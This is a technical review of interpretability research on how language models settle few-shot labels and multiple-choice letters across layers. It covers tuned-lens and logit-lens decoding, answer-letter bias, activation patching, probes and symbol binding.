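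The number of times a label appears in the prompt affects accuracy. In Liu's test with two animals, Qwen3-8B classified 42 percent of dogs correctly when seven of eight demonstrations said "cat", and none when all eight did. The order of the demonstrations also matters. One correct "dog" demonstration just before the query raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent, while the same demonstration in first place had no effect. Liu also tried calibration that corrects for the label probabilities on an empty query such as "N/A", but on this task it left a 40-point gap between one-label and balanced prompts.

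The token at the answer position can also bias the prediction toward a label, because its embedding is the first term in the running sum. When Cho and colleagues replaced the colon before the labels in an SST-2 prompt, final accuracy fell from 91.6 percent to 91.4 percent with "@", 78.9 percent with "hello" and 71.5 percent with "positive".

Different spellings of a label can split its probability. Suppose a layer gives "positive" 0.20, "Positive" 0.15 and "negative" 0.30. Scoring only the lower-case words selects "negative", although the two spellings of "positive" total 0.35. An experimenter can add the spellings' probabilities if each spelling starts with a different token. Krishna Kumar avoided the problem by letting the model write up to three tokens and matching the first word to a label. Decoding a middle layer gives only a distribution over the next token, so this method cannot be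 used there. The method also left some answers unmatched, including 12.2 percent of those on IMDb without demonstrations.

Tokenizers split the same label differently, so scores from two models may not measure the same thing. Tao and colleagues score only the first piece of each label. In most of their models the first piece of "sports" is the whole word, but in Mistral-7B it is "s", which could begin thousands of other words. Mistral-7B's first piece of "positive" is "pos".

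The prediction at the answer position cannot distinguish labels that begin with the same token. Liu tested "very positive" and "very negative" on three models, which gave "very" a probability of 0.74 to 0.98 after demonstrations with these labels. To find the class, Liu added "very" to the prompt and measured the probability that "positive" came next. It was 0.80 to 0.86 when every demonstration had the label "very positive", and 0.05 to 0.17 when every demonstration had the label "very negative". A logit-lens study of these labels would likewise have to decode the state at "very", one token after the usual answer position.

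## Fixed answer options in four-shot prompts

Tao and colleagues' patching results suggest that a model first determines the class and then expresses it in the prompt's label words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, October 2025, revised March 2026) describes something close to the reverse order, in which the first half of the network raises the valid answers to the top of the vocabulary ranking and the second half selects among them. It also claims that the earliest layers predict common words such as "the", whatever the text. Both claims rest mainly on the tuned lens, and the second depends on what that lens returns when a hidden state gives it little information.

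### Two phases in the ranks

Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts with four demonstrations for four tasks: MMLU exam questions with the options A to D, SST film reviews with the options "positive" and "negative", sentence inference (NLI), and paraphrase detection (MRPC). They ran the prompts on GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. At every layer, they decoded the answer position with the tuned lens, found each option's rank in the whole vocabulary, and averaged that rank over the prompts.

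In the first phase, called option collection, the mean ranks of the valid options improve until the options hold the top ranks. In the second, called option reasoning, the options stay there while the model settles their order. The boundary between the phases is the transition layer, the first layer at which all the top tokens are options. For MMLU, the top four tokens must be A, B, C and D, and for SST, the top two must be "positive" and "negative".

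Ranking against the whole vocabulary is what makes the first phase visible, since a label-restricted score ignores every token except the options.

The first phase could occur without the model using the question, because four demonstrations that end in single letters already make another single letter likely. Liu's models similarly gave much of their probability to nonsense labels that had appeared in demonstrations. The claim that there is a second phase is more interesting, but mean ranks are poor evidence for it.

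### What an average over prompts hides

Mean-rank curves sorted by letter show a preference for a letter very well, but they can't show whether the model has chosen correctly. Suppose the right answers to a set of MMLU questions are spread evenly over the four letters, and a model gets every question right. "A" then ranks first on a quarter of the questions. On the rest it ranks second, third or fourth, which averages to third if the wrong letters come in no particular order. Its mean rank is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5, and the same holds for the other three letters. A model that ranks the letters at random produces the same four mean ranks.

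The same thing happens with two labels. If half the reviews are favourable and "positive" has a mean rank of 1.25 against "negative", the model ranks "positive" first for three quarters of the reviews. Its accuracy is 75 percent if those are all the favourable reviews and half the unfavourable ones, but 50 percent if they are three quarters of each.

Ranks in a large vocabulary also have a long tail. If an option ranks second in 99 prompts and 20,000th in one, its mean rank is about 202. A few odd prompts can therefore make an option seem to emerge at a later layer than it usually does. A median would be less sensitive to them.

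In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) avoid the first problem by labeling each question's options by their order in the model's final output, then tracing the top option back through the layers. They use the logit lens and rank only the four letters against one another, so a random order would give the top option a mean rank of 2.5. Their prompts have no demonstrations and end with an opening bracket, after which the model should give a letter.

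The paper defines the hard decision layer as the one where the winner's mean rank improves most. The table gives the paper's results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, with 100 questions per model.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy just before | Accuracy at that layer | Final accuracy | Winner's mean rank, before → at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% | 2.42 → 1.01 |
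| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% | 2.54 → 1.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% | 1.97 → 1.36 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% | 2.45 → 1.73 |

In Qwen3-4B, the choice appears almost entirely in one layer. The other three models change more gradually than the term "hard decision layer" suggests. Llama-3.1-8B gains another 17 points after that layer, and Mistral-7B is already well above the chance level of 25 percent before it. Some layer must always show the steepest change, so finding one is less informative than finding that it stays the same across datasets. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the steepest change came at the model's usual layer.

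All four layers lie in the second half of the network, which agrees with Gupta and colleagues on when the choice becomes readable. But the two studies measure different things, and neither covers the whole claimed sequence. Aravindan and Kejriwal compare only the letters, so their results cannot show whether the options rise in rank within the full vocabulary. They also warn that another form of an option, such as "b" or "second", may rank higher at a middle layer, and their score does not count these forms.

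The labels on the answer options affect how abruptly the model appears to settle on an answer. On QASC, a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B with the labels A to D reached 70 percent accuracy at layer 25, the supposed point of decision, and ended at 72 percent. With roman numerals, it reached only 57 percent at layer 25 but ended at 77 percent.

### A lean towards "A" and "positive"

Gupta and colleagues found that the middle layers lean towards "A" on MMLU and default to "positive" on SST. Either tendency could come from the model, the prompt or the decoder, and mean ranks alone do not show which.

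Models favor some answer letters over others. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports that llama-30B chose A, B, C and D on 34.6, 27.3, 22.3 and 15.8 percent of a set of MMLU questions. It attributes much of this imbalance to the letters themselves, since the model gives some of them more probability before it takes the options' content into account. In very small models, this preference alone can determine the answer. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) scored 435 models of 51 to 355 million parameters on 2,000 MMLU questions. Their probabilities differed on every question, but the most probable letter never changed, and every model's accuracy was within five questions of 24.2 percent.

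The preference also depends on which symbols stand for the options. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) reports that replacing the usual letters with other symbols lowered Llama-2-7B's MMLU accuracy without demonstrations from about 42 to 26 percent. The model's imbalance between the options rose from 8.5 to 33.8, where zero means no imbalance.

GPT2-XL, the smallest model in the four-shot study, has a strong bias towards "A", at least without demonstrations. Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, tested it only on questions whose right answer was not "A". It chose "A" on 17 percent of a set of logic puzzles, 70 percent of ARC-Challenge questions and 98 percent of CommonsenseQA questions. They used the logit lens to measure how much each layer's MLP added to "A" compared with the right letter. Layers 37, 38 and 44 of 48, counting from 0, contributed most to the bias. The last one or two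 layers favoured the right letter, but too weakly to cancel the effect of earlier layers.

Those layers are in the last quarter of GPT2-XL, so they cannot explain a lean that already appears in the middle layers, unless four demonstrations move the bias earlier. However, Li and Gao's results point to another source, because the push towards option A is partly a push towards the English article "a". When they decoded single vectors from the responsible MLPs, one in GPT2-XL gave "a", "an", "of", "and" and "the" among its top tokens, and one in GPT2-Medium gave "a", "an", "another" and "something".

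Decoding a layer can also confuse the option label "A" with the word "A". Gupta and colleagues print the top tokens at each layer of Llama3-8B for one MMLU prompt. At layer 4 they are "A", "The", a quotation mark and "someone". This "A" is surely the start of a sentence, but a tally of option ranks would treat it as the first option. B, C and D are not common words, so they don't have this problem. A tuned lens trained on ordinary text has learned how often "A" opens a sentence, so part of the bias toward "A" may come from the decoder.

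*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* estimates a model's bias toward particular answer letters by moving the option texts among the letters on a small share of the questions, then removes that bias from the model's predictions on the rest. Experimenters could use the same procedure to measure letter bias at each decoded layer. Averaging over all orders of the options cancels out the effect of their content and leaves the letter bias, though the result would still combine the model's bias with the lens's.

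The default to "positive" also has several possible causes. Tony Zhao and colleagues, whose calibrated rule Halawi and colleagues adopted, found that few-shot models are biased towards the most frequent label in the demonstrations, the label of the last demonstration, and words that are common in ordinary text. With only four demonstrations, changing one label in an even split to "positive" makes the split three to one. If the labels were balanced in number and order, the bias towards common words would remain, and again it could come from the model or from the lens.

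### Film-review states in an exam question

Gupta and colleagues tested the two phases with activation patching. They copied the hidden state at the answer position of an SST run into the same layer of an MMLU run, then ran the remaining layers. The MMLU demonstrations end in letters, while the answers in the SST prompt are "positive" and "negative".

After patches in the early layers, the model still answered with a letter, because the later layers could still attend to the MMLU demonstrations and retrieve the letters from them. Patches in the deeper layers made the model answer with a sentiment word. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, this switch occurred close to the transition layer found with the tuned lens.

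The switch is useful evidence because it appears in the model's own output and does not depend on the lens. It shows that by a certain depth the answer position holds enough information to determine which *kind* of word comes next. It also supports using the tuned lens to find that depth in three of the models.

Passing this test does not show that the model chooses the answer after fixing what kind of answer to give. Once a state carries the final word "positive", it also carries the information that the answer is a sentiment word, so a model that fixed both at the same layer would pass too. A stricter test would compare patches from favourable and unfavourable reviews. If, for a few layers, the patched run gave a sentiment word but not reliably the source run's word, the kind of answer would be fixed before the answer itself.

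Tao and colleagues' patches between label sets are closer to this stricter test, and they showed the opposite order, with the class represented before the label word was determined. Their models and tasks differ from those of Gupta and colleagues, but the two results may also be compatible. The label words can rise in rank because the demonstrations make them likely, while the class is encoded along a direction that the lens does not decode as either word. Later layers then convert the class into a difference between the two words' scores. On this reading, the choice becomes readable at the option reasoning stage, but much of the computation behind it may happen earlier.

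Work on the size of each layer's contribution fits this reading. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measured what each layer adds to the hidden state in Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models, and found that layers in the second half add much less, with a sharp change midway. Small additions can still reorder four answer letters with nearly equal scores. It seems less likely that the model solves an exam question in these later layers, although the size of the additions isn't enough to establish that.

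### The transition that the lens misplaced

In Llama3-8B, the newest of the four models, the transition layer did not predict where the patched output switched. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to their rule, which requires the top tokens to be exactly the answer options. On SST, "neutral" ranked among the top tokens around the transition, though it is not an option. On MMLU, three of the four option letters reached the top four, and sometimes one of the options appeared in lower case. The options rose in rank early, but the top tokens did not match the exact set until much later.

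A further problem is that the rule requires the *losing* option to rank second, so a confident model can fail it when another spelling of the winning option ranks second instead. In their printed SST example, the top two tokens at layers 24 to 26 are both "positive", once with a leading space and once without. At layers 27 and 28 they are "positive" and "neutral", and "negative" does not rank second until about layer 29 of 32. By then "positive" had led for some ten layers.

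To avoid this, the experimenter could use a looser rule, adding up the probabilities of each option's spellings and taking the first layer at which the options together hold more than half the total. This rule would count two spellings of "positive" as support for one option, whereas the original rule counts them as a failure. It would not help if "neutral" really held much of the probability.

"Neutral" ranks high even though it is not a valid answer in the prompt, so these layers cannot have picked out exactly the words that the demonstrations allow. They favour words of the right type, and the list narrows to the permitted ones only later. "Identifies the valid options" is therefore too strong a description of this stage in Llama3-8B. Gupta and colleagues found the cause after the prediction had failed, so it needs to be tested separately on other recent models.

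### Do early layers guess common words?

Before the options appear, the tuned lens returns mostly common tokens. To study this outside few-shot prompts, Gupta and colleagues cut passages of English Wikipedia at random word boundaries and decoded the next-token prediction at each layer. They grouped the vocabulary by frequency: the ten most common tokens, the next 90, the next 900, and the rest. In Pythia-6.9B, over 75 percent of the top tokens at the first layer came from the group of ten. They conclude that early layers produce statistical guesses because they have little context, and later layers refine these guesses into words that fit.

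The logit lens gives a different result for the same states, with most of its top tokens in the early layers coming from outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues discount this result because the logit lens is known to decode early layers badly, and because that group contains tens of thousands of tokens and would make up most of any haphazard selection. These are fair reasons to distrust the logit lens here, but they don't independently support the tuned lens.

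An objection to the guessing claim follows from how the tuned lens learns. Training makes its output q match the model's final distribution p by minimizing the average KL divergence. Suppose a state told the lens nothing about the text, so that it had to return the same q every time. Write p̄(v) for the average final probability of token v over all texts. The loss is then

E[D_KL(p ‖ q)] = E[Σ_v p(v) log p(v)] − Σ_v p̄(v) log q(v)

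The first term does not depend on q, and the second is smallest when q = p̄, so the best lens for an empty state returns the average token frequencies. If the state holds a little information, the best lens returns the average over all texts that produce the same state, which is still close to p̄.

Looking only at top tokens exaggerates this. If "the" has the highest average probability, at 5 percent, a lens that always returns p̄ ranks it first on 100 percent of texts, even though the hidden states contain no guess.

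An affine lens can come near this solution. If its matrix is zero, only its constant vector b is left, and every text decodes to the same distribution. One vector cannot set tens of thousands of token frequencies exactly, but frequency seems to need few dimensions. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) examined the constant vector in GPT-2's final normalization. In GPT-2 Small, the dot product of this vector with a token's row of the unembedding matrix had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency. Removing the vector raised the KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the true word frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83.

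So in that model, much of the preference for common words enters when the state is decoded. The effect is smaller in larger models, and in GPT2-XL the divergence rose only from 0.14 to 0.17. For the models that Gupta and colleagues used, the objection therefore rests more on the constant that the lens learns than on the one already in the model. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) shows that a constant can supply the preference for common tokens. Its translation models started training with the final bias set to each token's log frequency. With that bias removed after training, the models no longer gave common tokens higher probability, and the trend appeared to reverse.

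A decoder can learn very little from early states. In *Darkness Visible*'s 12-layer model, the tuned lens ranked the true next token first for 9.0 percent of tokens after the first layer, and for 3.5 percent when decoding the embedding alone. "The" makes up about 4 to 5 percent of the text in Gupta and colleagues' corpora, so a decoder that always answered "the" would do roughly as well as the tuned lens did on the embedding.

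### Two checks on the tuned lens

Gupta and colleagues recognized that the common tokens might come from the lens, and ran two checks. In the first, they averaged each token's probability over many texts at several layers of Pythia-6.9B and compared these averages with those at the final layer. The tuned lens's averages matched the final ones closely, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in the early layers. They concluded that the tuned lens does not add probability to common tokens.

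That conclusion is correct but does not answer the objection. A lens that returned p̄ for every input would match the final averages perfectly. The match shows only that the lens is unbiased in Belrose and colleagues' sense, and training pushes any tuned lens towards that. If the lens had a separate adjustable constant for each token's score, the best fit would make the averages exactly equal. So the first check confirms that training worked, but it provides little evidence about what the early states contain.

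Gupta and colleagues also argue that an artifact of training would appear at every layer, since each layer's lens minimizes the same loss, whereas the common tokens dominate only in early layers. But a training artifact would also fade in later layers, because the lens falls back on token frequencies when the state is uninformative, and later states contain more context.

In the second, better check, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, which gave it about as much weight as a token from the third frequency group. But "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers, far ahead of the tokens in that group.

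This result would count strongly against the objection if the lens could set every token's probability freely. With weights w(v) on the tokens, the best output for an empty state would then be proportional to w(v) p̄(v). The probability of "the" would drop from about 4.5 percent to about 0.005 percent, and "the" would no longer be among the top-ranked tokens.

The tuned lens cannot do this, because every score passes through the same unembedding matrix. "Of", "and", the comma and the other common tokens kept their full weight. If common tokens share a direction, as Kobayashi and colleagues found in GPT-2, then training the lens to raise the others also raises "the". Training does little to correct this. Giving 4.5 percent of the probability to "the" multiplies every other token's probability by 0.955, so learning an exception would reduce the loss on those tokens by only 0.046 nats.

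The check therefore rules out the explanation that "the" dominates because its own share of the loss is so large. The lens may still supply common tokens as a group, and reducing the weight of the top ten or hundred tokens would test that more directly. Another control would be to train a lens on mismatched pairs, with each state matched to the final output for a different text. Such a lens can learn only the averages. If its top tokens at the first layer looked like those of the real lens, the supposed guesses could be produced without any information from the state.

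The answer also affects the paper's related claim that models settle on easy words in earlier layers. With the tuned lens, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it at about layer 20. Gupta and colleagues got similar results when they recorded the last time a token crossed a rank threshold instead of the first. But a lens that returns "the" by default when there is no evidence for another word would give early values on both measures whenever the final word is "the". Gupta and colleagues also tested early decoding and found that layer 10 matched the final token almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words, but this check used the tuned lens too.

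## Multiple-choice letters and the answers they stand for

To answer a lettered question, a model has to find the right option and then output the letter beside it. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, call matching an answer to its letter "symbol binding". The rise of the valid letters in rank and the lean towards "A" concern only the letters, so neither shows when a model has found the answer.

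By some middle layer, the hidden state at the answer position may encode that the second option is right. As with film reviews labelled "A" and "B", the direction that encodes this may favour no letter, in which case a lens that tracks only "A" to "D" would do no better than chance. The model may also encode this information at an earlier token, such as the end of the second option, where a lens at the answer position cannot detect it.

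When accuracy stays near chance until a certain layer, Aravindan and Kejriwal infer that the model selects its answer at that layer. One of their comparisons casts doubt on this inference. On the same kind of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy before layer 18 was 28 percent with the labels A to D, 43 percent with 1 to 4, and 42 percent with roman numerals. With 100 questions, 43 percent is about four standard errors above chance, so some information about the answer was already present before layer 18, even though accuracy with letters was barely above chance. Qwen3-4B had no such difference between label sets.

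Final answers can understate a model's knowledge in the same way. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model family, on MMLU with five demonstrations. The 7-billion-parameter version got 26 percent right when scored by letter and 32 percent when scored by the text of the options. It also failed a synthetic test that only required choosing the option that matched a given word. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68 percent by letter and 65 percent by text.

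### One question in two orders

Reordering the options can separate a preference for an answer from a preference for a letter. Here is one question with its first two options exchanged:

```
Which metal is liquid at room temperature?

Order 1           Order 2
A. copper         A. mercury
B. mercury        B. copper
C. iron           C. iron
D. zinc           D. zinc
Answer:           Answer:
```

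The correct letter is "B" in the first order and "A" in the second. At each layer, the experimenter should track the four letters, their variants (such as "b" or "second"), and the first token of each metal's name.

| Leading token, order 1 | Leading token, order 2 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "mercury", letters level | "mercury", letters level | The model favours an answer but no letter yet |
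| "B" | "A" | The letter follows the answer |
| "A" | "A" | The model or the lens favours "A" or the first place |
| "B" | "B" | The model or the lens favours "B" or the second place |

The leading letter can still conceal a mixture. Let d be the score of "A" minus the score of "B", let λ be the preference for the letter "A" over "B", and let c be the preference for mercury over copper. If the two preferences simply add up, then

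d_1 = λ − c and d_2 = λ + c

so λ = (d_1 + d_2)/2 and c = (d_2 − d_1)/2. Suppose a layer gives d_1 = 0.4 and d_2 = 1.6. "A" leads in both orders, and a tally of leading letters would record nothing but a letter preference. Yet λ is 1.0 and c is 0.6, so the layer also favours the right answer.

A positive c could just mean that the model is biased toward the word "mercury" in any list of metals. To check, the experimenter can keep the same list but ask which metal most household wiring contains. If c reflects the answer to the question, it should become negative.

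Comparing these two orders can't separate the effect of the letter "A" from the effect of being first in the list, because "A" always comes first. To separate them, the experimenter also has to change the labels, for example by using Q, Z, R and X or by scrambling the usual letters.

### Twelve versions of each question

Wiegreffe and colleagues varied the order and the labels of the answer options. They took 1,000 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage. They also built a task called Colors, in which each question contains the answer ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?") and is followed by four colours as options. All the models named the colour correctly every time when they did not have to give a letter, so mistakes on the 105 lettered test questions come from the format.

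The main prompts had three demonstrations in the same format as the query. Their answers were "A", "B" and "C", so none had the answer "D". The researchers also ran prompts without demonstrations. For each question, they put the right option in each of the four positions and used three sets of labels: A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4. Averaged over the four positions, a model that always answers "A" scores 25 percent.

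They then analysed the best model from each of three families: Olmo 7B Instruct (32 layers), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (32 layers) and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct (28 layers). They applied two methods at the answer position, using only questions the model answered correctly.

The researchers used the logit lens, which they call vocabulary projection, to get the score and probability of each label and of the strongest other token at every layer. For activation patching, they ran a question with the correct answer at "A" and again with it at "B". They then copied the hidden state from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, and measured how the scores of the four letters changed.

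### Layer 24 and the layers after it

On Colors, layer 24 was the first layer of Olmo where a patch changed the predicted letter, and the later layers did not undo the change. Layer 24 also mattered most on HellaSwag, although layers 22 and 23 had a small effect. The decoded scores rose in later layers, with the largest increases for the predicted letter at layers 26 and 29.

For several layers, the state at the answer position could already determine the answer while the lens gave the letter only a small part of its eventual score. Someone using only the lens would therefore place the choice two to five layers too late. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model needs a couple of layers to turn the information into higher scores for the letter, and they regard negative results from vocabulary projection in earlier layers as uninformative.

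However, Olmo may not compute the answer in layer 24. When the researchers patched parts of layers, they traced the layer's effect to a single attention head, which may have copied a result the model had computed at earlier tokens while processing the options.

The later layers also help select the right letter, rather than only amplifying one that is already there. At layers 26, 27 and 29, attention raised the right letter above the other three, while the MLPs raised all four letters together. In each layer, at most a handful of the 32 heads had a noticeable direct effect on the letters. This pattern is consistent with the head at layer 24 bringing in the identity of the right option and later heads using it to find the letter.

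The demonstrations mainly affected the end of this process. Without them, Olmo's accuracy was similar, but the predicted letter no longer received nearly all the probability in the last layers. Comparing only the final probabilities could therefore overstate how much the demonstrations affected the choice. The key layers differed between models and with the number of demonstrations, but were largely the same across the three datasets.

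### First the place, then the symbol

When Wiegreffe and colleagues changed the labels rather than the order of the options, the key layer was 29 instead of 24. They copied states from a prompt labelled A to D into the same prompt labelled 1 to 4, with the right option in the same place. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the place of the right option and layer 29 the symbol at that place. If so, copying the layer 24 state changes nothing here, because it encodes only a place, such as "second option", and that place is the same in both prompts.

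When the answer choices were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen at first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. They then switched abruptly to the printed labels, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. When the labels were the numerals 1 to 4, the scores of A to D stayed negligible. A lens restricted to the printed labels would not show the earlier probability on A to D.

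The early letter is evidence about the model's choice only if it changes with the answer. If the correct answer is the second option, labeled "Z", an early "B" would show that option's position before its symbol. An early "A" regardless of the answer would only reflect the usual preference for "A", which Qwen also had at layer 20 in the ordinary lettered prompts.

The patch from letters to numerals kept the right option in the same place, so it cannot fully separate place from symbol. A model might treat "A" and "1" as equivalent, and then a state carrying "A" would also leave the answer "1" unchanged. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, solves this by changing both place and symbol at once. Suppose the right answer in the source prompt is the third option, labelled "K". In the receiving prompt, the third option is labelled "R" and the right answer is in a different place.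 The patched model should answer "R" if the patch transfers the place and "K" if it transfers the symbol.

On ARC-Easy, a method that learns which directions to replace produced the outcome expected for the place in up to 84 percent of cases in Llama 3.1 and 88 percent in Gemma 2. For the symbol, it reached up to 99 and 94 percent. Replacing the whole hidden state also worked in some layers, reaching up to 72 percent in Llama 3.1 and 74 percent in Gemma 2 for the place, and 100 percent in both models for the symbol.

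This is stronger evidence that models represent the answer's position separately from its label. The evidence is somewhat selected, because the benchmark drops questions the model gets wrong, the results come from the best layers, and the method trains its directions to produce exactly these outcomes.

### What the model holds before the answer position

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the model's choice at earlier tokens. Their prompts were zero-shot, consisting of one question, four options and "Answer: (". They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers) on 2,365 ARC-Easy questions and a version of Colors that replaces each object's name with "this object".

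Much of Wong and colleagues' evidence comes from the newline after each option. They trained probes rather than using the logit lens, which is poorly suited to this token because the text normally continues with the next label. The state after option B would therefore tend to decode to the start of option C, whether or not B is right.

One probe scored each option separately, using the model's state at that option's newline. It was weak in early layers and improved through the middle ones. After training on ARC-Easy, it also ranked the right colour first in every test question at layers 12 to 27 of the Llama model and 20 to 35 of Qwen. The right colour is the only option that repeats a word from the question, which makes these perfect scores less impressive. The ARC-Easy result matters more because its answers are not simply repeated words.

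A second probe predicted the winning option from a single state after the whole list. It became accurate in the middle layers at the newline after the last option, but at the tokens of "Answer: (" its accuracy stayed low until later layers and then rose sharply.

In the training prompts, the second option was always labeled "B", so this probe could have learned either the position or the letter. To find out which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels without retraining the probe. Suppose the labels run C, A, D, B and the second option is right. A probe that reads the position will still give its answer for the second option, while one that reads the letter will give "A".

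At the last option's newline, the probe tracked the option's position in the middle layers but did not detect its letter at any layer. Near the end of the prompt, it tracked the letter in late layers and no longer detected the position. This is the paper's best evidence that the model chooses an option before binding it to a letter, both in token order and in layer depth. The probe results alone do not show that the model uses the early position information.

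The researchers tested this by replacing only the part of the state that the second probe reads with the corresponding part from a prompt with a different answer. Patching at the last option's newline or at "Answer" had almost no effect on the output, but patching at the final bracket had a much larger effect. The winner recorded after the list may therefore be a by-product, or the model may use it along directions the probe did not find.

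Patches at the newlines of the individual options had a clearer effect. The researchers altered the original prompt by swapping either the letters or the texts of two options. They then copied states from the original run into the altered run, matching the options either by text or by letter. In the table, 0 means the patch did not change the score of the original answer letter, and 1 means the patch fully restored that score. The first number in each pair comes from replacing only the direction that the first probe reads, and the second from replacing the whole state.

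| What the altered prompt swaps | Options matched by | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | text | −0.01 / 1.02 | 0.05 / 0.76 |
| Letters | letter | 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.45 / 0.72 |
| Texts | text | −0.28 / 0.70 | 0.00 / 0.71 |
| Texts | letter | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 0.91 |

Wong and colleagues conclude from the first numbers that the probe's direction is tied to the symbol. A simpler explanation is that this direction marks an option as right. If "mercury" is right in both prompts, copying the mark from "mercury" in one prompt to "mercury" in the other changes nothing, so the result should be near zero. Matching the options by letter moves the mark onto the wrong metal, and the model then tends to output that metal's letter. On this reading, the patches are good evidence that the model uses early judgments of the options to choose among them.

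The second set of numbers complicates the claim that binding happens late. When whole states are matched by text, the patch hardly changes which option carries the mark, yet it restores most or all of the original letter's score. Something else in the state must cause this, most likely the option's letter, which comes just before its text. The model may connect each letter with its option as it processes the list, and retrieve the chosen option's letter only near the end.

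The order found by Wong and colleagues agrees with the layer results for Olmo, but the experiments used different models, and nobody has yet repeated the newline tests with demonstrations in the prompt. Demonstrations could change the timing because they show, before the query, that the answer should be a letter.

### When a component works through later layers

The relay in Olmo is an example of a more general problem with decoding. Researchers often decode the output of a single attention head or MLP to find out which tokens it favours. If the component adds a vector f to the state at the answer position, its direct effect on the score of token v is

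w_v · f / r

where w_v is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and r is the scale by which the final normalization divides. This leaves out everything that later layers do in response to f. The total effect, which activation patching measures, includes those responses.

Suppose a head adds a vector meaning "second option", which happens to lower the score of "B" by 0.1. A later head uses the vector to find the label of the second option and raises the score of "B" by 3. The first head's total effect is then to raise the score by 2.9, but judged by the direct reading alone, the head appears to work slightly against "B".

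Lieberum and colleagues found a real case in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, using MMLU prompts without demonstrations. They ranked its heads and MLPs by their direct effect on the right letter, relative to the average of the four letters. Of the 5,200 components, 45 accounted for 80 percent of the total positive direct effect. They then patched each of the 45 to measure its total effect. One head in layer 24 of 80 stood out because it had a small direct effect but a very large total effect.

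This head attends from the answer position to the end of the correct option's text. Its output helps later heads, which the paper calls correct letter heads, attend to the matching label and raise that letter's score. The researchers confirmed the link by changing only the path from the early head to the later ones, which shifted the later heads' attention towards a different letter. Decoding the early head's output directly would not reveal its main function.

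The correct letter heads seem to rely partly on an option's position in the list and partly on the familiar letters themselves. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A to D with random capitals, a simplified version of these heads' attention recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. Olmo and Qwen also needed extra steps to handle unfamiliar letters.

Direct readings can also overstate a component's importance. The two components with the largest direct effects in Chinchilla had much smaller total effects, possibly because later layers weaken scores that are already high. Total effects can be misleading too, since other components may compensate for the one the researchers changed. On questions whose answer was "B", nearly all 45 components had a negative total effect, which Lieberum and colleagues could not explain.

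In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) interpret a component by where its output goes. If the output feeds the unembedding matrix, they check which tokens it promotes. If it feeds a later attention step, they check which tokens it causes that step to attend to. They tested this method on small transformers trained for tasks such as copying a string, and have not applied it to large language models.

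In one of these copying models, an early step stores the preceding token at each position. In the string "k c f", the position of "c" stores "k". When the model has just written "k", a later step finds the position that stores "k" and copies that position's own token, "c". Reading the stored token as a prediction would give "k", even though the model uses it to find and output "c".

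## Word mappings with open answers

Few-shot tasks can also map a country to its capital or a verb to its past tense. The demonstrations show the pattern, but each query has its own answer, which usually hasn't appeared in the prompt. Label-restricted scores and calibrated accuracy don't fit these tasks because there are no fixed label words. Experimenters instead track the expected answer's rank in the whole vocabulary across layers. They can also track the query word, such as "Poland" when the answer is "Warsaw".

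### The query word before the answer

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) applied the logit lens to three tasks, usually with one demonstration in the prompt. In one task, the model had to name the capitals of 248 countries and territories. In another, it had to give the past tense of 1,567 verbs, in the form "Today I abandon. Yesterday I abandoned. Today I abolish. Yesterday I". The third used 200 puzzles about coloured objects. They list the colours in lower case, but the demonstration's answer has a capital letter, so the model has to turn "brown" into "Brown". The models were GPT-J, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM and four sizes of GPT-2.

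In one example, GPT-2 Medium is given Mogadishu as the capital of Somalia and has to name the capital of Poland. The model has 24 layers, numbered from 0, and those up to layer 11 decode to nonsense. "Poland" is the top token from layer 15 to 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end. Merullo and colleagues describe this as preparing an argument and then applying a function to it. On average, the query word ("Poland" in this example) rises and then falls as the answer replaces it. Most of the models showed this pattern, and it was clearer in those with more layers, perhaps only because they have more points to measure.

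The averages include only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the answer had to rank first in the final output. The rise of the query word is more informative. The decoder's tendency to return the input token, which affects BLOOM, cannot explain this rise, because the input token at the answer position is a colon, or "I" in the verb task. Attention must have brought "Poland" there from an earlier position.

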